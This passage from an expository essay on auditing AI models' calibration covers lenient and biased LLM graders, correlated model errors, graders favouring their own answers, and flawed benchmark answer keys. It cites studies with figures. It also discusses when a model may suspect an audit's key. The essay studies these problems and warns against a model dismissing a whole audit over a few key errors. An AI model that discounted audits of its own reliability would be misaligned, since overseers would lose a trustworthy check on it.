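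Even when a question only required looking up one figure in one paper, Claude Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers without the answer key and 30.0% with the passages. A paper may list figures for dozens of cells, and a figure for the wrong cell looks as plausible as the right one.

The study's data can also be used to test the correction. Without the key, Claude Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, compared with an average of 11.1% over all six systems. It reported a hit rate of 66.4% for that system, when the true rate was 52.6%. If an auditor corrected the 66.4% using the grader's average error rates, the result would be (0.664 − 0.111)/(1 − 0.111 − 0.307), or 95%. That is three times as far from the true rate as the uncorrected figure.

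Qwen3-8B graded the answers even more leniently than Qwen3-14B, which had written them, so self-grading may not explain Qwen3-14B's lenient marks. Both models ranked the system that worked from memory first of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Perhaps neither model had enough information about solar cells to detect a wrong figure. They also come from the same family and may share factual errors. Han and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because a single model wrote every answer.

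### When confidence and grading share a bias

A grader's mistakes do more harm if they depend on the same things as the model's confidence. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied this for AUROC, the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. They proved that if the grader's errors have nothing to do with confidence, once we know whether an answer is really right, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5, the value for pure chance. Their formula simplifies to

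measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5)(c + d − 1),

where c is the share of accepted answers that are right and d is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. If c is 0.9 and d is 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.71. But every way of measuring confidence shrinks by the same factor, so the best one still comes first as long as c + d is more than 1.

If the grader is more likely to accept wrong answers when the model is confident, the measured AUROC is too high. The size of this error differs between confidence measures, so a worse measure can get a higher AUROC than a better one.

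Santilli and colleagues found that measures of a model's confidence can agree with grades partly because both respond to the length of the answer. They combined eight confidence measures with seven grading methods, on four sets of questions and four small models. One common measure multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each successive piece of its answer. Each probability is less than one, so long answers tend to get low confidence. Several common grading methods count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer and mark it down for extra words, so they also penalise long answers. Under grading by word overlap, length alone looked competitive as a measure of confidence, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

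The researchers also had four people mark each of 450 answers. The language-model graders agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. Because the people were told to compare each answer with the reference answer and ignore their own knowledge, this agreement is evidence that the models could apply an answer key, but it doesn't indicate whether the key was right.

Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model as both the grader and the source of the confidence could create the same kind of bias. They expect the effect to be limited because such graders make few mistakes. But their graders had the reference answers, and the solar-cell study suggests that mistakes are common without them.

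The same problem affects calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The grader accepts all the right answers. It also accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers given at 95%, which sound assured, but only 10 of the 40 wrong answers given at 60%. The first group's measured accuracy is therefore 95% instead of 80%. Across both groups, the grader accepts 25 of the 60 wrong answers. If an auditor used that average rate to correct the first group's measured accuracy, the result would be 91%, which would still hide most of the overconfidence. To correct it properly, the auditor would need human marks for answers given at 95%.

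Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of answer, such as long and short ones, but leave this for later work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and can let those rates differ between groups of answers.

Researchers can also make a confidence measure look better by choosing a grading method that favours it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Perplexity, a confidence measure based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own words, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons when they averaged over several language-model graders, and in 44.4% when they picked the most favourable grading method each time. They recommend averaging over several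 graders, and estimate that using four roughly halves the random variation in the results. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the graders make.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

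Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. All the models are now old, but the second result gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and people who had never met would also tend to pick them, so this kind of agreement doesn't prove that the models copied their mistakes from a common source. The cause hardly matters for an audit, because a grader that favors the same wrong option will accept it.

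Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because they lost marks for correct answers wherever the key was wrong.

A committee of models may be no better than a single model as a grader. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Used as an answer key, the vote would have marked that model's correct answers wrong on at least 6% of the questions.

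*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that graders gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Auditors therefore can't ensure that a grader is independent just by choosing one from a different company.

### Do graders favour their own answers?

The grader that accepted three-quarters of the wrong treaty answers is plausible. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about medical images, then had each model check its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Text graders also tend to err toward accepting answers, though less strongly. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that three of the best small graders made about 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer.

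Jin and colleagues then had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each grader was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A grader that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias in eight graders of written medical answers. Each favoured its own model's answers, including graders whose own answers were among the weakest, and the quality of the answers did not explain the preference.

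Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that these results reflect gaps in models' knowledge rather than models recognising their own work and going easy on it. When a model judges its own wrong answer, it is judging a question it has already got wrong. If it doesn't know enough to answer the question, it may not know enough to judge the answers either, and it will often prefer a wrong one whoever wrote it.

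One test of whether graders favour their own answers compared two choices on the same question. In the first, the grader chose between its own wrong answer and a better one. In the second, another model's wrong answer replaced its own. Only the difference in how often the grader picked the wrong answer counts as self-preference. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, had seemed to favour its own inferior answers to reading questions 35.3% of the time, but the difference was only 6.5 points. Across 16 older models and nine sets of questions, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Half of the results lost their statistical significance, though some self-preference remained.

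Jin and colleagues' adjustments don't fully answer this objection. The grader could have answered many of the questions that other models got wrong, but none of those it got wrong itself. Another of their results supports the more ordinary explanation. When they asked a model to answer a question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. Favouritism towards its first answer can't explain this, because the model hadn't seen that answer.

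Under both explanations, the grader in the treaty audit is most lenient where the model is wrong, but the remedies differ. If the problem were favouritism, the auditors could fix it by using any other model as the grader, but if it is ignorance, the new grader also has to know the answers or be able to look them up.

Asking a grader to answer the question before grading is one way to make it use its own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps graders that are accurate in the subject, but a grader that is confident in its own wrong answer will use that answer as the key and penalise right ones.

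Asking the model a narrower question can work better. Jin and colleagues had the model find the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival one, then look for that feature without being told which answer it supported. In the treaty example, the model would describe the top of the last digit instead of deciding whether 1871 is correct. This test caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the graders had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones, so it is still much less reliable than an answer key.

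### Right answers marked wrong

Mistakes in the key can also count against the model. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 400 answers at 95% confidence and gets 380 right, but the key is wrong on 60 of those 380. The auditors will mark only 320 answers right and report 80% accuracy, the same figure as in the treaty audit. Sixty mistakes in the key could therefore hide a model's overconfidence or make a calibrated model look overconfident, depending on whether they favour the model.

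Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found errors in the answer key to a test written by leading physicists. The test had 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers that nobody could guess or look up. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50. Two other questions had left a convention unspecified, so the researchers widened the key to accept each reading the models had used.

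In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics tests. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In another, the question didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

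Physicists threw out 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam as flawed, which raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The rise alone proves little, because the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and removing any 86 of those would have raised the score to about 82%. The evidence that the questions were flawed is the physicists' judgement of each one. If they were right, much of a strong model's apparent overconfidence on these questions comes from flaws in the exam.

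Automatic software tests can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real programs and counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of these tests. Although people had already screened this version to remove bad problems, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it audited rejected correct repairs. This can happen if, for example, a test requires an error message with exact wording that the model had no way of knowing.

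An answer key computed from data can also contain mistakes. Han and colleagues found that six of their 755 solar-cell answers relied on records with implausibly high efficiencies. At least some of those records came from cells measured under indoor light. Leaving out the six questions barely changed the results.

### When a model may suspect the key

When an answer key marks a model wrong, the chance that the key is wrong instead depends on how often each makes mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, key errors cause only about 8% of the disagreements between them. If the model is wrong on 1%, they cause about two-thirds. So as a model improves and the key stays the same, a growing share of the answers marked wrong are actually right, which helps explain why the physicists found so few genuine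 errors.

To judge whether an audit's answer key is wrong, a model needs some estimate of its own reliability on similar questions. It can't base that estimate on its own conviction, because that is what the audit is testing. It could use an earlier audit with a carefully checked key, or evidence about the key itself, such as errors found by reviewers or two reputable registers that give different dates. A model can also fairly object that a question has two reasonable readings if other people can see both.

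Getting the same answer repeatedly is much weaker evidence against the key. Ansari and colleagues describe a question that asked for the sum of three factors. On all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. A model can also wrongly judge a question to be faulty. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, GPT-6 Astra dismissed two of their problems as impossible to solve, but both had solutions.

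If there are grounds for suspecting the key, reviewers should check it on a random sample that includes answers marked right as well as answers marked wrong. Checking just the answers marked wrong can raise the hit rate but never lower it. Suppose reviewers re-examine the treaty model's 80 answers marked wrong and decide that 20 of them were right. The hit rate rises to 85%. But if the model and the key also share 20 mistakes, perhaps from the same misprinted reference book, the true hit rate is still 80%. The reviewers should also work without knowing which answer is the model's and which is the key's, so that they don't defend the key or defer to the model.

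A few proven mistakes in the key don't justify the model in dismissing the whole audit. Even with a hit rate of 85%, it would be overconfident by ten points. Reviewers would have to overturn 60 of the 80 marks against it, and find no answers wrongly marked correct, to raise its hit rate to 95%.
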